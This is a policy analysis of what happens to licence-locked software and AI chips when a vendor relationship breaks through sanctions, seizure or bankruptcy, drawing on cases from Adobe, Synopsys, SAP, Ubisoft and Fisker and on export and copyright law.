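In 2019, Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, nearly cut off all its users in Venezuela. That August, President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which froze the Venezuelan government's property in the United States. Adobe interpreted the order much more broadly, as a ban on almost all dealings with anyone in Venezuela. In October it announced that it would deactivate every account there, according to Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019).

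Adobe mostly rents out its programs through Creative Cloud, a subscription that it checks over the internet. Tsai (2019), in *Adobe to Ban Users From Venezuela*, quotes Adobe's first notice to users in Venezuela, which gave them until 28 October to download their stored files and ruled out refunds. But on 9 October Adobe told the photography site PetaPixel (2019) that customers who had bought directly from Adobe would get refunds by the end of the month.

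The US government gave Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela, so Adobe never carried out the plan. It promised to restore any lost access within a week and added 90 free days to each subscription.

Even without that licence, some programs would have kept working after the accounts ended. Creative Cloud programs can run offline for up to 99 days on an annual plan and 30 days on a monthly one. An annual subscriber who last connected on 28 October could have worked until early February 2020 by staying offline.

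### Chip-design software in China

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and check the designs before manufacture. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, together control more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025). In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department sent each of them a letter restricting exports to China. Cadence's letter required a government licence for any deal involving a party in China or a Chinese military user anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025).

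New supplies stopped within days. By 29 May, customers in China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre, according to a chip designer cited in Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). The next day, Synopsys told its staff in China that it was blocking sales and deliveries and taking no new orders. The halt covered all customers in the country, including people working there for foreign companies, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Synopsys also closed its support website to Chinese customers.

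The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that software customers had already licensed from all three suppliers worked normally until the licences expired. But customers could not renew their keys, place new orders or update the ready-made circuit designs licensed along with the software.

The effect of such a halt depends on how long the keys last. The restrictions on Synopsys were in force for 34 days, from 29 May to 2 July. If each key were valid for a year and renewal dates were evenly spread, about 9% of its Chinese customers would have needed a new key during that period. A six-month halt would have affected half of them, and a year-long halt all of them.

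The suppliers restored service in stages. By mid-June, Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and circuit designs and partly reopened its support website, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). At the end of June, one Chinese chip designer said the foreign tools were available again but it still could not update its licences. The Commerce Department then withdrew the restrictions as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to speed up exports of critical minerals. TrendForce reported that Synopsys received the department's letter on 2 July and expected to resume full support within three business days (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had restored full access by 3 July, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025).

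The halt was so short that it is weak evidence of what would happen once most keys had expired. Chinese suppliers had begun offering free trials by early June, and The Wire China reported that the ban benefited them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* said their tools were good enough for 7-nanometre and older chips, but not for the most advanced designs. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that smaller Chinese firms use unlicensed copies of the foreign programs. Expiring keys would have had little effect on those firms.

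### Microsoft and SAP at Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost two suppliers in the same week, with very different effects. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025.

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* (Outlook Business) reports that employees lost Outlook email and the Teams messaging service, and that the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff in the meantime. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite having "fully paid-up licences", according to *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025). Paying in advance did not help because the email and files were on Microsoft's servers.

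Nayara went to court, and on 28 July the judge gave Microsoft two days to appear (Kaurav, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft said it was in talks with the European Union about continuing service (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

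The German company SAP supplies Nayara's core business software. On 24 July 2025, SAP's Indian subsidiary stopped supporting it. The programs seem to have kept running, because Nayara asked the court to restore support and protect its continued use of the software, rather than to restart anything. Bansal (2025), in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, lists what it had lost:

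- keys for installing the software on new hardware
- keys for customising the software or moving it to another system
- the support website
- help from SAP's specialists.

Nayara could therefore use the software it had but could not freely change it. India introduced new sales-tax rules on 22 September 2025, and Nayara said it could not make the necessary updates. A hardware failure would have caused a similar problem, because replacement hardware needed a key that SAP would not issue.

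The court refused urgent relief in September 2025. On 21 September 2026, it ordered SAP India to restore full support immediately, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). The judge warned that unsupported software could fail or have serious bugs and security flaws, and noted that Nayara meets around 8% of India's energy needs. On 18 November, the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* reported an order for support to continue.

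Microsoft's suspension interrupted Nayara's daily work within a few days, but after almost 14 months without SAP's support, Nayara was still an important fuel supplier. The comparison is useful because the customer and the sanctions were the same in both cases. However, there is no public record of how much extra work Nayara's staff did to keep the unsupported software running.

### Western software in Russia

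Many Western software companies, including Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and Adobe, stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022. Programs that customers had bought outright and installed on their own computers generally kept working.

Subscriptions and online services ended later. Microsoft stopped renewing Russian companies' subscriptions after September 2023. In March 2024, after the European Union banned the supply of some business software, Microsoft began cutting Russian organisations off from more than 50 cloud products. By then, about two years had passed since the first announcements, giving customers time to copy their data and find alternatives.

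Some users turned to unlicensed copies. The newspaper *Kommersant* reported in 2022 that Russian web searches for pirated Microsoft software had risen by 80–250%, though searches show interest rather than use. Unlicensed software was already common. BSA, a software industry group, had estimated that 62% of the software installed on Russian computers in 2017 was unlicensed. A supplier's refusal to renew licences would therefore have left much of the country's software unaffected.

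Russian competitors also grew quickly. Astra Group, which makes a Linux-based operating system, increased its revenue from about 5.4 billion roubles in 2022 to about 17 billion in 2024. Government mandates account for part of this growth. In March 2022, President Putin banned state bodies from using foreign software in critical infrastructure from the start of 2025, so some customers would have had to switch even if Western suppliers had stayed.

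Russia's experience probably understates how hard it would be to replace locked AI chips. A company that has written a substitute program can copy it for every customer at almost no cost, but a country that lost the use of its AI chips would have to manufacture or import each replacement.

### The music stores of 2008

In the 2000s, many online music stores sold songs with copy protection. The buyer paid once and could keep the song permanently, but each computer needed a key from the store's licence server to play it. Once a computer had the key, it could check the key locally.

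Three large American stores announced in 2008 that they would shut these servers:

| Store | Planned shutdown | What customers were offered |
|---|---|---|
| MSN Music (Microsoft) | 31 August 2008 | After complaints, Microsoft kept the server running until at least the end of 2011 |
| Yahoo! Music | 30 September 2008 | Coupons for unprotected copies from another store, or refunds |
| Walmart | 9 October 2008 | After complaints, Walmart kept the server running |

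The songs would have kept playing on computers that already had keys, but a customer who bought a new computer, or in some cases reinstalled the operating system, would have needed a new key. The stores advised customers to copy their songs onto ordinary audio CDs, which the licences allowed.

A music collection would therefore have disappeared gradually as its owner's computers wore out. If each computer was equally likely to need replacing at any time over the next five years, 20% of customers would have lost their songs after one year and 60% after three, unless they had made copies. Operating licences tied to particular chips could have a similar effect, even if they never expired, because replacement chips would need new licences.

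None of the three stores released a program to remove the protection from songs people had already bought. The stores were selling other companies' music, so they probably needed the record companies' agreement to release one. Yahoo's offer achieved much the same result by giving customers new copies without protection.

### Adobe's final unlock for CS2

A final unlock is a last release from the supplier that lets a product run without further permission. Adobe provided one for Creative Suite 2 (CS2), its 2005 package of design programs, which included Photoshop.

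CS2 customers had bought a permanent licence, but they had to activate the programs through Adobe's server after installing them. Adobe retired the server in December 2012, then posted versions that did not need activation, along with serial numbers that worked for anyone.

The download page was open to the public, and news sites reported in January 2013 that Adobe was giving the programs away. Adobe replied that only people who had already bought CS2 were entitled to use them. It had no practical way to enforce that condition, because the new versions no longer contacted its server.

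Adobe later withdrew the downloads. Owners who had saved the unlocked version could still reinstall it, but those who had only their original discs could not. A final unlock therefore requires the supplier to release an unlocked version and someone to keep a copy of it.

### The Crew

*The Crew*, a racing game that the French company Ubisoft released in 2014, needed a connection to Ubisoft's servers even in single-player mode. Ubisoft stopped selling it in December 2023 and shut the servers on 31 March 2024, citing server infrastructure and licensing constraints. The game became unplayable for everyone, including people who had bought it on disc. Ubisoft offered refunds only for recent purchases.

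The closure prompted the American video maker Ross Scott to start Stop Killing Games, a campaign for publishers to leave games playable when they end support, without having to run servers forever. Ubisoft has since added an offline mode to *The Crew 2* but did not restore the first game. In September 2025, about 17 months after the shutdown, fans released replacement server software that made the first game playable again.

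The campaign's petition to the European Union closed in July 2025 with about 1.4 million signatures. The organisers submitted nearly 1.3 million verified signatures in January 2026, and the European Commission then had to reply formally within six months. The British government, responding to a separate petition, said it had no plans to change consumer law.

*The Crew* shows that a one-off purchase gives little protection when the supplier's server runs part of the product. Removing a licence check would not have made the game playable, because the server did more than check whether customers had paid. Most proposed operating licences for AI chips are simpler in this respect, because the chip can do all its computing without the authoriser.

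### Fisker's electric cars

The American carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024 after building about 11,000 Ocean electric cars. Owners could still drive the cars, but the phone app, remote functions and software updates depended on Fisker's online systems.

American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, had agreed to buy more than 3,000 unsold Oceans for up to $46.25 million. In October 2024, it objected, saying Fisker had told it that the cars' data could not be moved to a server outside Fisker's control. It then agreed to pay another $2.5 million, or roughly $750 per car, for five years of access to the software and online services.

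Individual owners had less bargaining power, so they formed the Fisker Owners Association. The association has helped members get parts and software repairs, and has worked with American Lease to replace the online services Fisker had run.

Fisker did not provide a final unlock. The new operators needed access to its code and systems, and they had to pay people to run them. The Oceans remained drivable while their owners negotiated. A bankrupt AI chip vendor could leave its customers in a similar position, but they would have much less time to organise if their chips needed a new licence every week.

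### Perpetual licences and server checks

The cases differ in the kind of licence, where the product checked it and whether the supplier helped customers after leaving:

| Product | Licence | Check | What customers lost first | Final unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela | Expiring | Server, with time allowed offline | Accounts, if the plan had gone ahead | No; the government allowed service to continue |
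| Chip-design software | Expiring | Local, with periodic new keys | Downloads, support and renewals | No; the government lifted the ban |
| Microsoft at Nayara | Paid in advance | Server | Email and data | No; Microsoft restored service |
| SAP at Nayara | Long-term | Local, with new keys for changes | Support and new keys | No; a court ordered service to resume |
| Western software in Russia | Both kinds | Both kinds | New sales, then subscriptions and cloud services | No general release |
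| Protected music | Perpetual | Local, with a server for new computers | The ability to change computers | No; extensions, refunds or new copies |
| Adobe CS2 | Perpetual | Server at activation | The ability to activate | Yes |
| *The Crew* | One-off purchase | Server throughout play | The whole game | No |
| Fisker Ocean | Outright purchase | Server for online functions only | App functions and updates | No; buyers paid for access |

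A perpetual licence did not reliably predict how long a product would last. People who had bought *The Crew* lost it immediately when its servers shut down, while Chinese chip designers whose keys had not expired kept working throughout the American ban. Where the licence checks ran on the customer's own computer, both sides had time to negotiate, and several of the disputes ended before many licences had expired.

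A hostile holder of governed chips would benefit from the same delay. With yearly licences, the average chip would run for another six months after the vendor relationship broke down.

### Why an export-control vendor would withhold a final unlock

A software or entertainment company uses a lock mainly to protect its sales. Once it stops selling a product, the lock brings in little money, but the server still costs money to run. Customers left with nothing may also be less willing to buy its next product. Adobe had little to lose by unlocking seven-year-old programs.

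Even then, a company may refuse because it wants customers to move to a newer version or needs permission from the owners of music and other licensed material. Rewriting a game to work without its server can also cost more than the company expects to gain in goodwill.

An export control protects a government's interest, which doesn't end when the vendor leaves. If the United States banned Nvidia from serving a Chinese data centre, unlocking the data centre's chips would give the customer what the ban was meant to deny it. Nvidia would probably need government permission to send the unlock. It would also still be selling similar chips elsewhere, so it would have a commercial reason to keep the lock secure.

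A final unlock is also hard to limit to honest customers. If the vendor released it as signed firmware for a whole chip model, smugglers and people holding seized chips could install it too. The vendor could not take it back, just as Nvidia could not recall the driver that removed its mining limit.

In Petrie's 2025 design, even a willing authoriser could not keep a chip running indefinitely with one last licence, because the allowance would run out or be lost at the next power cut. Publishing the signing key would let owners produce their own licences, but it would also end the licensing control over every chip that relied on that key.

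The hardest case is a vendor that closes while most of its customers are following the rules. Those customers would have as good a claim to a final unlock as the owners of CS2 had, and the vendor would have no future sales to protect. The government would still have reason to object, because an honest owner could later sell an unlocked chip to someone not allowed to have it.

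## What does the law allow vendors and owners to do after a break?

Export controls and sanctions often treat repairs, software updates and technical advice as separate supplies, so after a cut-off a vendor may need government permission to send even a free security patch. Owners have some rights to bypass a lock without the vendor, but these depend on the country and the type of product, and lawmakers wrote none of them with AI chips in mind.

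### American rules on servicing and updates

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software as well as goods, so sending a firmware file to a customer abroad can be an export. An operating licence is also a file, but no known public ruling settles whether renewing one would count as exporting software.

For most customers, the EAR allow some repairs. *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying. It covers updates that only correct errors in lawfully exported software, provided they go to the same customer as the original and add no functions. It also covers the minimum software needed to operate lawfully exported equipment. A licence renewal would fit better under this second provision because it doesn't correct an error.

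The exception usually stops applying once the government restricts the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* lists ten general prohibitions, and ordinary licence exceptions apply only to the first three. The fifth covers exports to restricted users, such as companies on the Entity List, and an exception applies to it only if the rules specifically name that exception. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully could therefore lose access to bug fixes on the day the government lists its owner.

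The tenth prohibition covers smuggled chips. Nobody may "service, in whole or in part, any item subject to the EAR" if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. The same rule bars buying, storing or using the item, and no licence exceptions apply. On paper, the rule applies to the Shenzhen workshops that repair banned Nvidia chips, although their work is legal in China.

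Location reporting could give a vendor the knowledge that triggers this prohibition. If Nvidia learned through Fleet Intelligence that a chip had been smuggled, sending that chip new firmware might be illegal, even if the firmware repaired a broken governance lock.

The government can apply the tenth prohibition to individual machines and later lift it. In September 2025, it removed eight of the Belarusian airline Belavia's aircraft from a public list that blocked their maintenance and repair, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). A letter authorised the servicing. Officials could presumably list chips by serial number too.

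The table simplifies how these rules would apply to an AI chip abroad:

| Chip's situation | Security patch | Licence renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully exported to an unrestricted customer | Allowed, if it only corrects errors | Probably allowed |
| Lawfully exported, but the owner is now on the Entity List | Normally needs a government licence | Probably needs a government licence |
| Known to be smuggled | Barred without special authorisation | Probably barred without special authorisation |

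### The European Union's ban on technical help

The EU's main trade sanctions against Russia are in *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, which many amendments have expanded. It defines technical assistance broadly, as "any technical support related to repairs" and to other work such as maintenance, testing and manufacturing. According to the EU aviation safety agency (EASA) page *What does “technical assistance” mean?*, the term includes training and spoken advice.

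The definition of "technical assistance" even covers safety-related information, as EASA's *Does the definition of “technical assistance” cover the provision of safety-related information?* confirms. If a similar ban applied to AI chips, a vendor might break the law by explaining a security flaw to a customer by phone.

Since 18 December 2023, Article 5n(2b) of the same regulation has banned the supply of software for business management, design and manufacturing to the Russian government and companies in Russia. The European Commission's *Software* (2024) states that the ban "also covers software updates" and aims to deprive Russian users of the latest developments. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to wind down existing contracts, which is why Microsoft began cutting off cloud products that month. A Russian company can't get around the ban through a subsidiary in the EU, because the subsidiary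 may not supply its parent either, according to the European Commission (2026).

AI chip firmware is not on the list of banned programs. It would fit better under the regulation's controls on sensitive technology, which treat updates more leniently. *EU Russia Sanctions*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary of the Commission's guidance, describes an exemption for software updates that can include remote configuration and monitoring. Both the user and the use must be non-military, and the exporter must notify the authorities when it first uses the exemption for each recipient. Companies linked to Russia's defence industry can get help only on narrow emergency grounds.

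A Russian accounting department may therefore be unable to get a patch that a civilian owner of more sensitive equipment can still receive. Russian companies also can't lawfully replace lost chips by renting computing power from the EU because, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*, the Commission counts access to GPUs as a banned service.

### The temporary licence for Huawei

The US government has previously allowed updates to continue after a cut-off. It added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Within a week it issued a temporary general licence, which let any company deal with Huawei in certain ways without applying for permission.

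The licence covered maintaining existing networks and equipment and supporting existing handsets, as *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019) explains. It also covered security research needed to keep existing networks reliable. Companies had to certify that they qualified and keep records for officials to inspect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License*. Anyone who wanted to do more had to apply for an ordinary licence, which the government would normally refuse.

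In August 2019, officials clarified that suppliers could send bug fixes and patches for existing software versions as long as these did not enhance what the product could do, according to Cooley's *Commerce Department Extends Huawei Reprieve, Adds 46 Affiliates* (2019). A vendor that normally combines security fixes with new features would have to separate them to meet such a condition.

The first licence lasted 90 days. The government extended it five times, each time by six weeks to three months. It announced the first extension on the day the licence was due to expire, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Extends Huawei Temporary General License and Clarifies Certain Limitations*. With the last extension, in May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce warned users to prepare for the licence to end and said the extra time was a chance to move to other suppliers.

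The temporary general licence for Huawei transactions expired on 13 August 2020, after about 15 months. The US government replaced it with a permanent but much narrower permission, limited to security research on networks already in full operation, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020).

The Huawei case is good evidence that a government can treat support for products in use separately from new sales, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a banned owner of AI chips. The target in that case was Huawei, the maker, and many of those who needed the updates were its customers, including American rural telephone companies. In a cut-off of AI chips, the target would be the customer.

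Late extensions would also be more dangerous for chips with operating licences. If permission had lapsed for a week, Huawei's phones and networks would have kept running on their existing software, but chips with 7-day licences renewed only at expiry would all have stopped.

### American law on breaking locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, generally forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. The law has some permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary ones every three years.

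The current exemptions, published in the Federal Register (2024), allow circumvention when it is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair certain lawfully acquired products, including cars, boats, farm vehicles, consumer devices and medical equipment. The Copyright Office also considered an exemption for repairing commercial industrial equipment (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024), but the final rule limited it to equipment for preparing food in shops and restaurants. A café can therefore unlock a broken ice-cream machine to repair it, but a data centre has no equivalent exemption for a GPU.

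Adding AI servers to the list might not help much. For most of these products, repair means restoring the device to its original specifications. A chip that stops because its operating licence has expired is working as specified, so removing the licence check might not count as repair.

The exemption for abandoned video games fits better. Players may modify a lawfully acquired game when the copyright owner has "ceased to provide access to an external computer server" that authenticates it. The copyright owner must have announced the end of support, or the server must have been unavailable for at least six months. The game also has to be playable without copyrighted content from the server, so *The Crew* might not have qualified. An abandoned AI chip with a licence check would be in a similar position, but the exemption doesn't cover it. Even if it did, an owner whose chips stopped after a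 week could have to wait six months before modifying them.

Another exemption allows good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, including testing for flaws and correcting them. It would partly protect the outside researchers CNAS wants to pay to examine AI chips. It might also let the owner of an abandoned chip fix a security flaw, but it would be hard to argue that an expired licence is a security flaw.

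None of these exemptions lets anyone sell unlocking tools. The law separately bans trafficking in them, and the Librarian's exemptions can't lift that ban, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). This matters for owners who are allowed to get past a lock but don't know how.

The next set of exemptions will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which it will re-examine after manufacturers and others opposed it. The Office is also taking comments on new proposals, including a class on bypassing software locks to make repairs.

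The medical exemption has the strongest support from the courts. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from device manufacturers. The court accepted that the software was mainly functional and that repairs did not harm the market for it. Owners of AI chips could make a similar argument for firmware, but a governance lock would raise national security concerns that the medical case did not.

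### Does copyright law protect a chip's licence check?

Section 1201 protects locks that control access to copyrighted works, and it is unclear whether every governance lock does so. In 2004, one appeals court refused to apply the section to a lock on printer cartridges. Another refused to apply it to a garage-door opener, requiring a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement. In 2010, a third appeals court rejected that requirement in a case about the game *World of Warcraft*.

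A firmware lock on an AI chip has a fairly strong claim to legal protection, because firmware is a copyrighted program. Petrie's embedded blocks control arithmetic circuits directly, so the chip's owner could argue that the blocks don't restrict access to any copyrighted work. No court is known to have considered such a design.

The government could use export law instead of copyright. The ninth general prohibition in the EAR forbids anyone to violate the conditions of an export licence. If a licence required the buyer to keep a governance feature working, disabling it could break export law even if a copyright exemption applied.

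### Owners' rights in the European Union

EU law gives software owners a more general right to fix errors. Under the 2009 Software Directive, a lawful buyer can make the changes needed to use a program for its intended purpose, including corrections, unless the contract has specific terms on the matter. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), a Belgian public body had analysed a supplier's program and disabled a faulty function. The EU Court of Justice held that this rule allows a lawful buyer to do so to correct errors that affect how the program works.

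The ruling could help the owner of an abandoned chip whose licence check malfunctions. It gives less support to an owner whose check works correctly but who can no longer get the licence renewed. The directive also requires member states to act against people who distribute tools made solely to get around software protection. Newag's lawsuits in Poland may clarify what the law allows independent repairers to do.

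The EU's 2019 ecodesign rules for servers also require makers of many models to offer free firmware security updates for at least eight years after they put the last unit on the market. That could prevent support from ending early while the maker is in business, but a bankrupt vendor has nobody to write the updates.

### Countermeasures in Russia and China

Russia has made local companies less dependent on foreign vendors' consent. In 2022, it legalised parallel imports, which let traders bring in genuine goods on a government list without the brand owner's permission. It also set compensation at zero for patent owners from "unfriendly" states when the government authorises the use of their patents. Since 2020, sanctioned Russian companies have been able to take disputes to Russian courts even if their contracts name a foreign court.

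These measures help an owner find parts and resist lawsuits, but they don't create a general right to break software locks. A government plan in March 2022 proposed lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that supported sanctions, but it is not known to have become law.

Chinese law puts more pressure on the vendor. Article 12 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies. The injured party can sue for damages and an order to stop. Separate rules from the same year allow the Ministry of Commerce to forbid compliance with particular foreign laws. China can also use its unreliable entity list to restrict the trade and investment of foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers.

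A vendor with a Chinese subsidiary could therefore face a lawsuit in China for refusing to renew an operating licence and a penalty in the United States for renewing it. An early case under Article 12 concerned an unpaid bill and was settled at the Nanjing Maritime Court, so it gives little guidance on software or repairs. The Indian ruling that ordered SAP's local subsidiary to resume support for Nayara shows how a court can create a similar conflict without a special law against sanctions.

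A Chinese court could order a local subsidiary to renew licences, but the order would achieve little if only the American parent held the signing key. Chinese owners may have some freedom to study the licensing mechanism. China's copyright law bans circumvention but makes exceptions for security testing and for reverse-engineering research on software, as long as people don't give others the means of circumvention.

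### How a cut-off can weaken a governance lock

A ban on updates is meant to hurt the customer, but it can also weaken the vendor's lock. If the vendor needs permission to patch a flawed licence check, the ban makes the government's own control harder to maintain.

Governments could avoid this by treating different kinds of support separately. They might stop renewals of operating licences while still allowing patches that repair the lock, as the Huawei licence allowed fixes but not new functions. The owner would still have to install the patch, and would have little reason to if the vendor offered nothing else.

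After a seizure, anti-circumvention law offers almost no protection. A state that has taken foreign chips can authorise its own engineers to unlock them, and an American or European court has no practical way to stop it. Section 1201, the American ban on circumvention, also exempts authorised intelligence and security work by American government agencies.

The law has more influence over companies outside the seizing state. The tenth general prohibition could deter a foreign repair firm or a buyer of the seized chips if they knew of an export violation and feared American penalties. It would make it harder to get parts and expertise or to resell the chips, but it could not keep them locked.

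## Can the features be designed to survive a break?

Better design can help on-chip governance features cope with a break, but no single design handles a cut-off, a seizure and an abandonment equally well. A feature that fails closed keeps control of seized chips, but it also shuts down the chips of honest owners whose vendor has gone bankrupt. One that fails open does the reverse. The most promising remedies let people who know what has happened decide whether the chips keep running, but vendors and governments would have to set up these remedies before the chips are sold.

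### Why no default suits every break

All three kinds of break look the same from inside a chip, because valid licences simply stop arriving. Designers therefore have to choose one default response for all of them:

| | Chip stops (fails closed) | Chip keeps running (fails open) |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The holder can't use the chips without defeating the lock | The holder gains working chips |
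| Abandonment | Honest owners lose working hardware | Honest owners keep working, but the rule gets weaker |
| Cut-off | Suits a government that wants to shut down existing data centres | Suits a government that only wants to stop new sales |

A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let s be the chance of a seizure and H the harm done if seized chips keep running. Let a be the chance of an abandonment and D the damage done if honest owners' chips stop. Leaving cut-offs aside, failing closed does less expected harm when:

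**s × H > a × D**

If abandonment is five times as likely as seizure, failing closed is better only if a seized fleet would do more than five times as much harm as shutting down an honest buyer's fleet. Governments and buyers may also weigh these harms differently, because the buyer bears the harm of a shutdown while most of the harm from a seizure falls on other people.

A vendor could make chips fail closed by default only in places where the risk of seizure or diversion is high. The first stage of CNAS's plan comes close to this by giving operating licences to chips bound for such places. But smugglers would then look for the chips that fail open.

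### Longer licences and reserves

Longer licences and stored reserves help both honest owners and hostile holders, and they may still run out before a bankruptcy is settled. Fisker's largest buyer was still arguing about access to the cars' software about four months after the company filed for bankruptcy, when 90-day licences would already have expired.

Licence length also affects how quickly a chip has to install repairs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version it allows. An owner with three months left on a licence could then ignore a repair for that long. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but are a burden for isolated sites. For those sites, they suggest data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, so licences can enter but nothing can leave by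 the same path. In Petrie's embedded design, the nonces would still need another way out.

A trustee, instead of the owner, could hold the reserve of licences. In Petrie's firmware design, the authoriser could sign a year of weekly licences for each chip in advance. The trustee would release them one at a time after a bankruptcy and withhold them after a seizure. This would not work with the embedded design, which accepts no licences signed in advance.

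### Sharing the licence keys

Several parties can share control of licensing so that it continues if any one of them closes or refuses to sign. Petrie and Aarne describe a k-of-n rule for approving firmware updates, which would also work for licences. The chip stores the public keys of n authorised signers and accepts a file once k of them have signed it. Renewals stop if more than n − k signers refuse or lose their keys, and an outsider needs k keys to take control.

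The table compares three rules for five signers. It assumes that each signer has a 10% chance of dropping out and each key has a 10% chance of leaking, all independently.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance that renewals stop | Chance that outsiders gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

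Shared keys help most with abandonment. If the vendor is one of five signers and three signatures are enough, the other four can continue renewals after the vendor closes.

The effect of a cut-off depends on whether the other signers support the ban. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect buyers from sanctions by a single government, so a government that wanted to use chips as leverage would probably reject it. It would also let one friendly state keep seized chips running.

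The signers may be less independent than assumed in the table. Allied governments often impose sanctions together, so five allied signers could offer little more protection than one. In Petrie's embedded design, the keys are part of the circuitry, so the signers would also have to be chosen before the chips were made.

Signing a firmware fix is also much easier than writing one. A group of states could renew licences without the vendor, but to fix a flaw they would need the firmware's source code, its design documents and engineers who understood them. Even with shared keys, the chip's designers must still choose whether it stops or keeps running if too few signers agree or the owner can't reach them.

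Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. This would make a final unlock less risky, because publishing one key would unlock only one batch. But it would also unlock any smuggled or seized chips in that batch.

### Verification data held by a third party

Attestation can continue without the vendor if someone else holds the data needed to check it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a table listing every chip's public key. The manufacturer would normally supply it, but for international agreements, each party that monitors production could publish its own copy, and outsiders could compare the copies for discrepancies. With a trusted table, a verifier would no longer depend on the vendor's certificates, which expire. The table would be easy to store, since entries for 10 million chips, at 100 bytes each, would take up one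 gigabyte.

Keeping the data current is harder, because someone would have to investigate reports of stolen keys and flawed firmware and warn verifiers. A well-funded custodian could take over this work after an abandonment. After a cut-off, the custodian could continue only if its own government allowed it to serve the banned customer. After a seizure, the custodian would add little, because the vendor could still revoke the stolen chips' keys.

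### Tamper evidence and inspections

Inspections can replace many on-chip features if inspectors can get into the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and setting up cameras to check that none leave. Seals would show whether anyone had opened the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras to AI chips would take two to ten person-years, and that the results would be ready to use within one to three years.

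Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for checking new chips at the factory that also works for inspections. If someone has tampered with n chips and inspectors examine a random share p of the fleet, then:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>**

In a fleet of 10,000 chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 100 have been altered, but only a 26% chance if 10 have. Inspections are therefore much better at catching large-scale tampering than a few altered chips. These figures assume that tampering always leaves visible signs, and Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals have reportedly been defeated.

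Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects to the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act because operators could move evidence before a scheduled visit. Rehman says visits should be random or at very short notice.

Inspections are most useful after an abandonment, because inspectors need little from the vendor beyond records of what untouched hardware looks like. After a cut-off, inspectors need the holder's consent, which a government might obtain by making inspections a condition of lifting the ban. After a seizure, the holder has no reason to let inspectors in.

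Supervising repairs adds to the cost. Petrie and Aarne suggest controlled maintenance procedures so nobody can use a repair to disguise tampering. At yearly failure rates of 3.3% to 9%, a fleet of 10,000 chips would need about 1 to 2.5 repairs a day. If an inspector had to watch each one, a large site would need permanent inspection staff.

### Limits fixed in silicon

A limit built into the chip survives all three kinds of break, but nobody can correct it, as the H800's outdated link-speed limit showed.

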